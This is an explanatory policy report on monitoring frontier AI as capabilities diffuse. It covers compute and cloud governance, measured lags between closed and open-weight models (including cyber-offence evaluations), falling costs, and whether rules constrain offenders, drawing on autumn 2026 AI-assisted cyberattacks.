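# Monitoring powerful AI as capabilities spread, and the problem of actors who ignore the rules

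## What a monitoring regime watches and why spreading capability strains it

An AI monitoring regime is a set of rules, checks and penalties that lets an authority find out who builds, holds or uses powerful AI and act on that information. The authority is usually a government agency, but chip sellers, data-centre operators and AI developers do much of the monitoring. Interest in such regimes comes largely from fear of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes criminal groups and state-linked attackers who already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. It also says that several developers put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

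Capability diffusion, the spread of an AI ability from its first developers to many other actors, makes any monitoring regime harder to run. An authority that at first monitors a handful of companies can end up having to monitor anyone with a good computer.

### Monitoring, licensing and prohibition

Monitoring in the narrow sense informs an authority but lets the developer decide whether to build or release a model. For example, a bill that reached the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would make developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Reporting duties vary in strength. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares them by whether they name an addressee, a trigger, a period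 and a consequence. A duty that lacks one of these is easy to neglect.

Licensing requires developers to get the government's approval before they proceed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which the government must clear a product for development, production and marketing, and takes its models from American aviation, drug and nuclear regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring permission even before training, so that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems. Critics object that licensing keeps competitors out, concentrates power and encourages licensed firms to capture their regulator.

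Prohibitions on a capability need more monitoring than prohibitions on conduct. Most of the 127 prohibitions counted in the comparison of twenty jurisdictions concern manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice. In those fields, older law already forbids the conduct, specifies who is bound and provides a way to enforce it. Bans on a capability are rarer in domestic AI law and have no comparable older law to build on. Enforcing them also requires finding out who has the capability, whereas police can prosecute a fraud without knowing who else owns the software.

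Actual proposals combine these powers. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026. The bill would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The government cannot block a model it does not know about, so even this bill would depend on monitoring.

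### One model, from chip to harm

Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, comes from specialised chips, and a leading training run takes tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers measure a training run's compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, traced and withheld from buyers, and only a few firms control the hardest steps in making them, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone can copy.

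When chips are sold, the manufacturer and its dealers know who is buying and how much, and either can turn a buyer away. A government can order them to, as the United States did in October 2022 when it barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. Those controls did not cover consumer chips, such as those in gaming computers, and these chips keep getting more powerful. The seller also learns nothing about the model that will run on a chip.

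The chips go into data centres, where thousands of them work as a single cluster and use a great deal of electricity. Most AI developers rent this capacity, and outside China three companies dominate the rental market: Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes four roles for such providers in a regulatory system. They can protect the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules. A provider knows who pays and how many chips the customer uses, and it can cut the customer off. A loose precedent is the decision by Amazon's cloud business to ban the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, a case cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). But some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no outside provider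 can monitor them, and an authority must ask the firm what happens inside or send inspectors.

Training a model takes weeks or months. The developer knows what data went in, how much compute the run used and how the model scores on tests. A cloud provider can see heavy computing use but usually little of what the model is learning to do. Governments used to see even less. Sastry and colleagues write that before late 2023, the US government typically learned of a new advanced model only when its developer announced it. Even the developer doesn't fully know what a model can do, because people often discover its capabilities only after training or release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives this as its reason for tying scrutiny to the amount of compute, which a developer can know beforehand.

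A developer decides how much access to give when it releases a model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users can reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and change the learned parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model. A developer can also withhold a model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. It gave access to about 50 industry partners, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

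A developer that openly releases a model's weights cannot take them back. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real obstacle for many casual wrongdoers, but a motivated one can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risk crosses borders and the release is irreversible. Theft could have the same effect on a model that its developer meant to keep private, though as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of stolen weights.

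How well a model's use can be monitored also depends on where it runs. The provider of a hosted model can inspect requests, filter answers and close an account. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider can do this, and the model's safeguards are easier to remove. If they rent the machine instead, the cloud company at least has a customer record.

Using AI to cause harm usually requires something else as well. These downstream inputs include synthetic DNA, laboratory equipment and, for a hacker, an unpatched computer system. A DNA supplier can see an order and refuse it, and the owner of a computer system can patch it and may be the first to notice an attack. Pilz and colleagues argue that screening DNA orders and controlling laboratory equipment could keep malicious people from making a pathogen even where the knowledge is widely available. But the *International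 AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how much material obstacles still hinder someone who wants a biological weapon.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Monitoring is easiest early in this sequence, where the objects are large, expensive and few. Whether it is useful there depends on what the authority wants to achieve. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two aims that often share a name. A frontier target concerns only the most advanced systems at any moment. An official with this target, such as one tracking how fast the leading developers are progressing, can follow the largest clusters and ignore the rest. A fixed-capability target concerns one set level of ability, however old or cheap it has become. Toner's examples are models that could guide a beginner through attacking the American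 power grid or making smallpox at home, where the harm to victims would be the same whether or not the model was state of the art.

To show why the second aim is so much harder, Toner imagines a world in which nuclear technology keeps improving, so that a bomb takes less and less uranium at lower and lower enrichment. At first, inspectors would only need to track large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would have to become more invasive over time, and it would also become less effective, because the people, materials and events to track would multiply faster than anyone could follow them. Real bombs have not become easier to make in this way. With AI, she argues, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only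 a couple of years later.

That interval is her rough estimate, and measured lags differ by task and method. The argument depends only on a steep fall in cost, not on an exact figure, and it isn't an argument against monitoring as such. She thinks export controls on chips will never stop a person from assembling eight processors in a basement, but could realistically limit how many actors can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier cluster may hold. She also values delay because it gives defenders time to prepare.

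It is easy to justify a regime by one kind of target and build it for the other. The Senate draft seems to be an example, though its text hasn't been published. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, describes the concern as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which is a fixed-capability target. But the bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. A rule with that scope could catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, but it would miss the same ability a few years later in another developer's cheap model unless the drafters add a test that stays the same as the most advanced models improve.

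### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two economic effects behind this. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach over time, and the performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. Both result from cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled roughly every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months. Together, those rates imply a roughly 160-fold fall in cost over four years. The recorded cost of training a model to that accuracy fell slightly more, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

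Image recognition is a narrow and well-studied task, and Pilz and colleagues concede that analysis of other fields is limited. Their one example from language models suggests that training costs have fallen there too. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

They then follow an unnamed "Capability X" through three kinds of actor: a large investor in compute, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. The large investor reaches it first. Further improvements bring it within reach of the company, and later the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to abilities that the other two cannot reach. The access effect therefore makes a fixed capability harder to monitor as more actors reach it, while the performance effect keeps monitoring the frontier workable,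 because new abilities still appear first among the same few big spenders.

The model rests on simplifying assumptions, and relaxing them can widen or narrow the gap between leaders and everyone else. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead. A performance ceiling narrows it. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so a bigger budget now brings little improvement on that task. Some dangerous abilities may never need a large budget. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and an authority that watched only the biggest training runs would miss a biological model of that size.

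The model also assumes that each actor uses only what it can train itself. Heim and Pilz stress in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that even then, keeping models closed doesn't stop the spread, since others can eventually afford to train their own. In practice, an open-weight release removes the training cost for everyone at once. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities, reduces the cost, and some researchers have managed it with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

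### Whom the rules meet

As an AI capability gets cheaper, a more varied group of people has it. *Regulatory Theory* defines "compliance" as the whole range of ways in which people and firms respond to a rule, in attitude as well as behaviour. An OECD report explains good and bad compliance partly by whether people know and understand the rule, and partly by whether they are willing to follow it. For AI, it helps to sort the people who have a capability into five groups.

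- Willing compliers will do what a clear rule asks, so it can change how they test, what they record and when they report.
- Careless firms have no quarrel with the rule but don't know it or don't get round to it, and reminders, inspections and fines can change their habits.
- Firms that look for loopholes keep to the wording and avoid the purpose, so a rule changes their conduct only as far as its definitions reach.
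- Criminals and terrorists ignore duties that the law lays on them, but a rule can change what law-abiding suppliers will sell them and how likely they are to be caught.
- Foreign states stand outside the authority's law, and a rule can change what they are able to buy from its companies but seldom what they decide to do.

A firm can move from one of these groups to another, for instance when a competitor gains from cutting corners. The difference is sharper between firms of any sort and determined offenders, who break rules on purpose and try to avoid detection. Criminals and terrorists are determined offenders by definition, and hostile states often are. As long as an ability requires a frontier cluster, an authority deals mainly with a few governments and with companies that it can locate and that have lawyers. Later, because of the access effect, it must also deal with people who could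 never have paid for the cluster.

States are a difficult case because they have far more money and skill than any gang. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so a state that cannot buy or train a model might steal one. But states can also bargain, and they have their own criminals and terrorists to worry about. In essays published by Brookings, members of an American-Chinese dialogue that has met since 2019 consider whether the two countries could coordinate against non-state actors' misuse of AI.

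## Measuring how fast a capability spreads

Toner's figure of a couple of years for a capability to move from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip was a rough guess. Researchers can measure an earlier stage of the same process, the lag between closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, and open-weight models. The lag is the time from when a closed model reaches a level of ability to when an open-weight model does. It is sensible to end the measurement at an open-weight release because afterwards no provider can decide who uses the ability.

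Published estimates of the lag for 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to ten, although the studies cover many of the same models. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests the researchers chose and how they counted, so an official who plans around an estimate needs to know how it was made.

### Counting the days

The simplest method needs only a score and a release date for each model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when its weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo,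 the leading American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a lag of 175 days.

By 3 December Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. The lag at a model's release measures how long an ability was available only in closed models. If the lag is counted to today instead, it measures how old the best downloadable ability is, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model arrives.

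The measured lag also depends on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* does the same subtraction with another Artificial Analysis index and finds lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months for the 23 models that set a new open-weight record. Raschka avoided that index for comparisons over time because its tests change between versions.

### One scale from many tests

Every test wears out. Once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly, it no longer separates them, and a test hard enough for today's models would have given older ones a score near zero. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* handles this by dividing the history into eras and using the benchmarks that mattered in each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which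 gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty:

expected score = S(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. S is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models link them. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test, the old and new models end up on the same scale. Examiners use the same family of methods to compare pupils who took different exams, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*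 (2026) uses a closely related method to rank 733 versions of AI models.

The resulting scores are estimates, and they change. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about 135 in Epoch's data from October 2025 and about 141 in the data for Epoch's May 2026 study. Epoch has also changed its statistical method, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new one gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A lag of a few index points is therefore hard to measure precisely, and basing a legal deadline on one would be unwise.

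Using this index, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models had been an average of three months, or about 7 points, behind the best closed ones since January 2023. Its second study, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, found a gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

### Four months, six or seven

Those two numbers from May 2026 seem inconsistent. Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes nearly seven months. A rough check also suggests a mismatch: GPT-5.5 scores about eight points above GPT-5, and OpenAI released it eight and a half months later.

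Most of the difference comes from a generous rule for what counts as catching up. For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It counts the days since that date and averages them over the whole period. To test significance, it randomly resamples the benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up, so an open-weight model that is probably somewhat worse can pass. When Epoch required its estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

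Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so comparing scores directly gives a lag of five months. If differences of up to three points count as noise, Kimi K2.6 also ties with the leading models of December. The lag then starts only on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models more than three points ahead, and it falls to two and a half months. Epoch uses a statistical test instead of a fixed margin, but that test also shortens the lag in the same way.

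The remaining difference, between six and seven months, is easier to explain. Dividing by 14 assumes steady progress, but the best score jumps whenever a company releases a new leading model. The gap is also uncertain. A gap of 7 points would give a lag of six months, and 11 points would give more than nine. Six months is the better central estimate for general ability in early 2026. Four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the scores, so it is the safer figure for anyone who must finish preparing before the ability spreads.

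### The lag in hacking ability

A general score can hide differences between abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index, it scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A regime with a fixed-capability target therefore needs the lag for the specific ability it targets. Researchers have measured hacking most closely.

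The cybersecurity version of Epoch's index put open-weight models six to seven months behind in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The lag is also measured to October, but GLM-5.3 was already out by 17 September, when an American government centre published its own assessment of the model. Measuring to the model's release would shorten the lag by at least four weeks.

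Anthropic's researchers measure the spread differently from Epoch. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April, was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the danger of its rival's open weights, but the disagreement with Epoch is mostly about which threshold to use. If the threshold is being able to build such attacks at all, GLM-5.3 had met it. If it is building them as well as Mythos Preview, which has 165 points on Epoch's cyber index, the capability had not yet spread by October. A legal definition of a dangerous capability would have to choose between those two thresholds.

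In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its own tests of two open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The first part consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and eight an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

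For the second part, AISI built simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that had not been among the leaders.

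AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the results from narrow tasks more than those from simulated networks, because it has only a few networks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls on one lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The networks also have no defenders. AISI did little to bring out the open-weight models' best performance, so they may be slightly stronger than the results suggest.

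The lag seems not to have widened again after the July comparison, even though none of the models in it had matched the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in spring 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, with weights available from November, performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with better security. That is a lag of around five months at a much higher level of skill. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a 291-task study in which Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months.

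The Lyptus study also shows why testers need to give each model the same token budget. With two million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours. With ten million, this rose to 10.5 hours. If one model got the larger budget and another the smaller, the comparison would partly measure the difference in budget.

### What the scores leave out

Developers can train a model with a particular benchmark in mind, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, make this harder. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between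 a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open-weight model doing so.

Training aimed at public tests probably explains part of that difference. Epoch AI lists the weaker private results among the reasons its four-month estimate may be too low. But private tests can also be biased. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where a poor setup can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private benchmarks, a mathematics test, which may have raised closed models' scores. So eight to ten months may overstate the lag in reasoning ability.

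The clock method also can't measure a lag until an open-weight model has caught up, so every figure here describes abilities that first appeared months ago. Nobody can yet say how long the newest abilities will remain exclusive to closed models.

The lag tends to be greater on long tasks, as it was on AISI's simulated networks. Mantell and Stewart write that when Epoch gave six models eleven pieces of its own office work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, where the leading closed models did best. But not all the evidence supports this pattern. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, got this estimate by fitting data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can handle.

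These comparisons leave out unreleased models until someone publishes enough scores for them. Raschka and Epoch both point out that a closed developer may have had an ability for months before its public model showed it. In that case, the true lag between the first model with the ability and the first open-weight one is longer than the published lag. Outside researchers cannot measure the true lag, but an authority that receives reports on unreleased models could.

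No one has measured the lag for some abilities. AISI warns that its cyber results provide no evidence about other fields, and none of these studies tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. To find the lag for such an ability, an authority would need a private test with a fixed pass mark. It would give the test, with the same number of attempts and tokens, to each leading closed and open-weight model, and record the release date of the first of each kind to pass. It would also need to test older closed models, since missing an earlier pass could make the lag look too short. The result should be a range, since a slightly different pass mark can change the measured lag by months.

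### The falling price of a fixed ability

Running a large model costs money even when downloading it is free, so the spread of an ability also depends on price. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch's finding that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and lower running costs are driving the price down.

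The rates that Pilz and colleagues collected roughly separate the effect of better hardware from that of better algorithms. Hardware alone cut the cost of a fixed amount of computing by about 29% a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed by about 60% a year. But the algorithmic rate comes from image recognition and applies to training, so it is only a loose guide to today's language models.

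Running costs, which are what most users pay, can fall much faster. AISI compared prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. If prices kept falling at those rates for a full year, they would drop roughly 15-fold for the first pair and 9,000-fold for the second. These rates differ too much to support a forecast. They also come from different companies' list prices, which depend on profit margins and competition as well as on technology. Still, within half a year of each Claude model's release, an open-weight model could do the same tasks for less than half the price.

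The absolute cost may matter more to an authority than the yearly rate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release, which a small gang or a single determined offender could afford.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the leading models within a year. That is shorter than Toner's figure of a couple of years, although benchmarks may overstate small models' abilities too. Because people can run these models at home, an ability can move out of the cloud companies' view soon after it becomes downloadable.

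### Whether the followers catch up

Pilz and colleagues expected the biggest spenders to keep reaching new abilities first. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that this lead will eventually matter little. By "meek models" they mean models trained on small budgets.

The argument rests on diminishing returns. A language model learns by predicting text, and its error falls towards a floor as training compute grows, with each tenfold increase in compute removing less error than the last. In an invented example, ten times the compute halves the error above the floor. A follower has 0.40 of that error left and a leader with ten times the compute has 0.20, so the gap is 0.20. If the follower's compute then grows tenfold and the leader's a hundredfold, the follower reaches 0.20 and the leader 0.05. The gap shrinks to 0.15 even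 though the leader's advantage in compute has grown from ten times to a hundred. The gap can never exceed the follower's remaining error, however much compute the leader uses, and cheaper computing and better algorithms keep reducing that error.

The arithmetic is sound, but small differences in error may still make large differences in what a model can do. On a 100-step task where any mistake causes failure, a model that gets 99% of steps right will finish about 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right about 90% of the time. The MIT argument also depends on a fixed training objective, predicting text, whereas leading developers now train their models on long practical tasks as well. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, similarly objects that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks.

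So far the measurements do not show steady convergence. Epoch's average gap was about 7 points in its first study and 8 in its second, and Mozilla counted 5 on 1 September 2026. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag had been growing since January 2025, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that it shrank from nearly ten months at the end of 2024 to between two and three and a half months. AISI found that the cyber lag narrowed and then held steady. The leading models are still improving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, above what an earlier trend would have predicted.

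If the MIT researchers are right, frontier targets will also become harder to monitor, because an actor with a modest budget could come close to the best systems without buying a large cluster. Fixed-capability targets will become harder to monitor either way, because even with a steady lag of six months, this spring's most advanced abilities will be on download sites by autumn.

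## Working out what rules can change when offenders ignore them

Once a model is on a download site, someone who wants it for fraud or sabotage can take it without asking anybody. A common objection to monitoring regimes starts from this fact. Step by step, it goes:

1. Determined offenders do not obey rules about AI.
2. So only law-abiding developers and users bear the cost of the rules.
3. So the rules fail to prevent the harm that justified them, and may add to it by holding back the people who could defend against offenders.

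Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, applies the argument to states. Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary in the US Department of Energy, expects democracies to comply openly with an international agreement on AI development, and authoritarian governments with secret research programmes to comply only when it suits them, with no way for anyone to check. Such an agreement would therefore restrain the democracies but not the most worrying governments.

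Koonin's case depends on AI development being hard to detect. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants and reactors that satellites can photograph. A biological weapons programme can fit in a laboratory, but a company that makes DNA to order may recognise a dangerous sequence. Koonin thinks AI offers no equivalent sign, because a computing cluster training a dangerous model looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather.

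Other writers stress rivalry with China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the Chinese government as using all the tools of state power to give Chinese companies an advantage in technological competition. An article in Lawfare notes that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of ever tighter American chip controls. This is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

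### How rules affect people who break them

A rule can hinder even offenders who ignore it by binding the suppliers they depend on. Koonin writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" to build capable AI, but a bank issues the card, a cloud company opens the account, and both keep records. Koonin accepts the same point for biology and recommends an international agreement on screening DNA orders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for an end to export controls that miss their aims, but also argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse.

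Rules on suppliers can hinder offenders even when they don't stop the purchase. The offender may have to pay a middleman, wait, or settle for a weaker model. Each attempt to get round a check can also leave evidence, such as a refused order or a false name, that police can investigate before anyone is hurt. Some people who would misuse a free and anonymous service will give up if they have to show identification.

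None of this helps much against someone who already has a downloaded model and a machine to run it on. The objection is right about the model in that case, and only the downstream inputs are left to control. Koonin's claim about detection is strongest for abilities that have become cheap and weakest for frontier training runs, which still need huge clusters.

Law-abiding developers do bear most of the direct burden, and Koonin thinks that slowing Western companies without slowing others would give away the lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that such leads don't last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri concludes that a few months' advantage is not worth giving up safety rules for good. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to drop rules to win a race. It is less useful for defending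 a fixed-capability target, because the same rapid spread shortens the time for which rules provide protection.

The burden on defenders may matter more than the burden on developers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. A rule that kept the best models from hospital security teams while criminals used open-weight ones would make that imbalance worse. A regime could therefore do the harm raised in the objection, but the remedy is to give defenders access, which doesn't require abandoning the regime.

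The last step of the objection also assumes that any successful offence means the rules have failed. If the rules stopped one attack in four, newspapers would still report many attacks. To judge the rules, an official would have to estimate how many attacks would have happened without them and what the reduction cost.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Many offenders still get through. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models without permission, so the person using the model is not the provider's customer.

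The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost. Their software was noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might not be. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, reports that the commission counted 2,094 incidents from 1 April to 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. There were fewer than 200 a month from April to June, 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October.

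The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several kinds of critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Skinner reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the American agencies they had targeted, and announced no arrests. It had also warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the hacking software that the NCSC named as the most prominent. Constantin reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) that the FBI's advice to potential victims includes containing attacks automatically and having a human approve payments.

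The Japanese figures count reports, and one attack can produce many of them. On 13 November a cyberattack on a single service, KARTE, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, more than the number of incidents reported to the commission in six and a half months. A private survey described in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) found 237 breach cases in all of November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services to businesses. The commission's 830 reports for half of October may therefore represent far fewer attacks. But its count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so it also misses some attacks.

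The link to AI is even weaker. *Double Trouble* reports that people think AI probably played a role in many of the breaches, but gives no number of confirmed cases. The timing of the British rise is also unclear. On 3 November, Martin wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of weaknesses software makers were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the marked rise to September. Either the reports arrived late or the two statements were based on different measures.

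The rise began around the time that open-weight models with strong hacking skills became available; GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September. That timing fits the idea that cheap models caused the rise, but a change in the attack software could also explain it. More importantly, nobody has counted the attacks that did not happen because providers turned customers away or people gave up. Without that number, the autumn record shows that some attackers get past existing controls, but not whether the controls are worth having.

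### Delay and deterrence

In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. That would mean an attack is worth about as much to the attacker as before but takes less time and effort.

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), Sytsma, a researcher at the think tank RAND, builds a framework from those two quantities. It assumes that an actor acquires an AI capability when its value to that actor exceeds the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors acquire the capability, so controls can weaken even if the government never changes them. Tools that raise the cost, such as export controls or rules for cloud companies, affect actors who are close to acquiring the capability, and delay them for a limited time.

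Some simple algebra, which is an illustration and not part of Sytsma's report, shows how much. Suppose a capability costs c today and the cost falls at a steady continuous rate g, so that after t years it is c × e^(−gt). An actor who values the capability at v will get it when the cost has fallen to v, which happens at

t = ln(c/v) / g

If a control multiplies the cost by m, the actor has to wait until ln(mc/v)/g. The difference is

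delay = ln(m) / g

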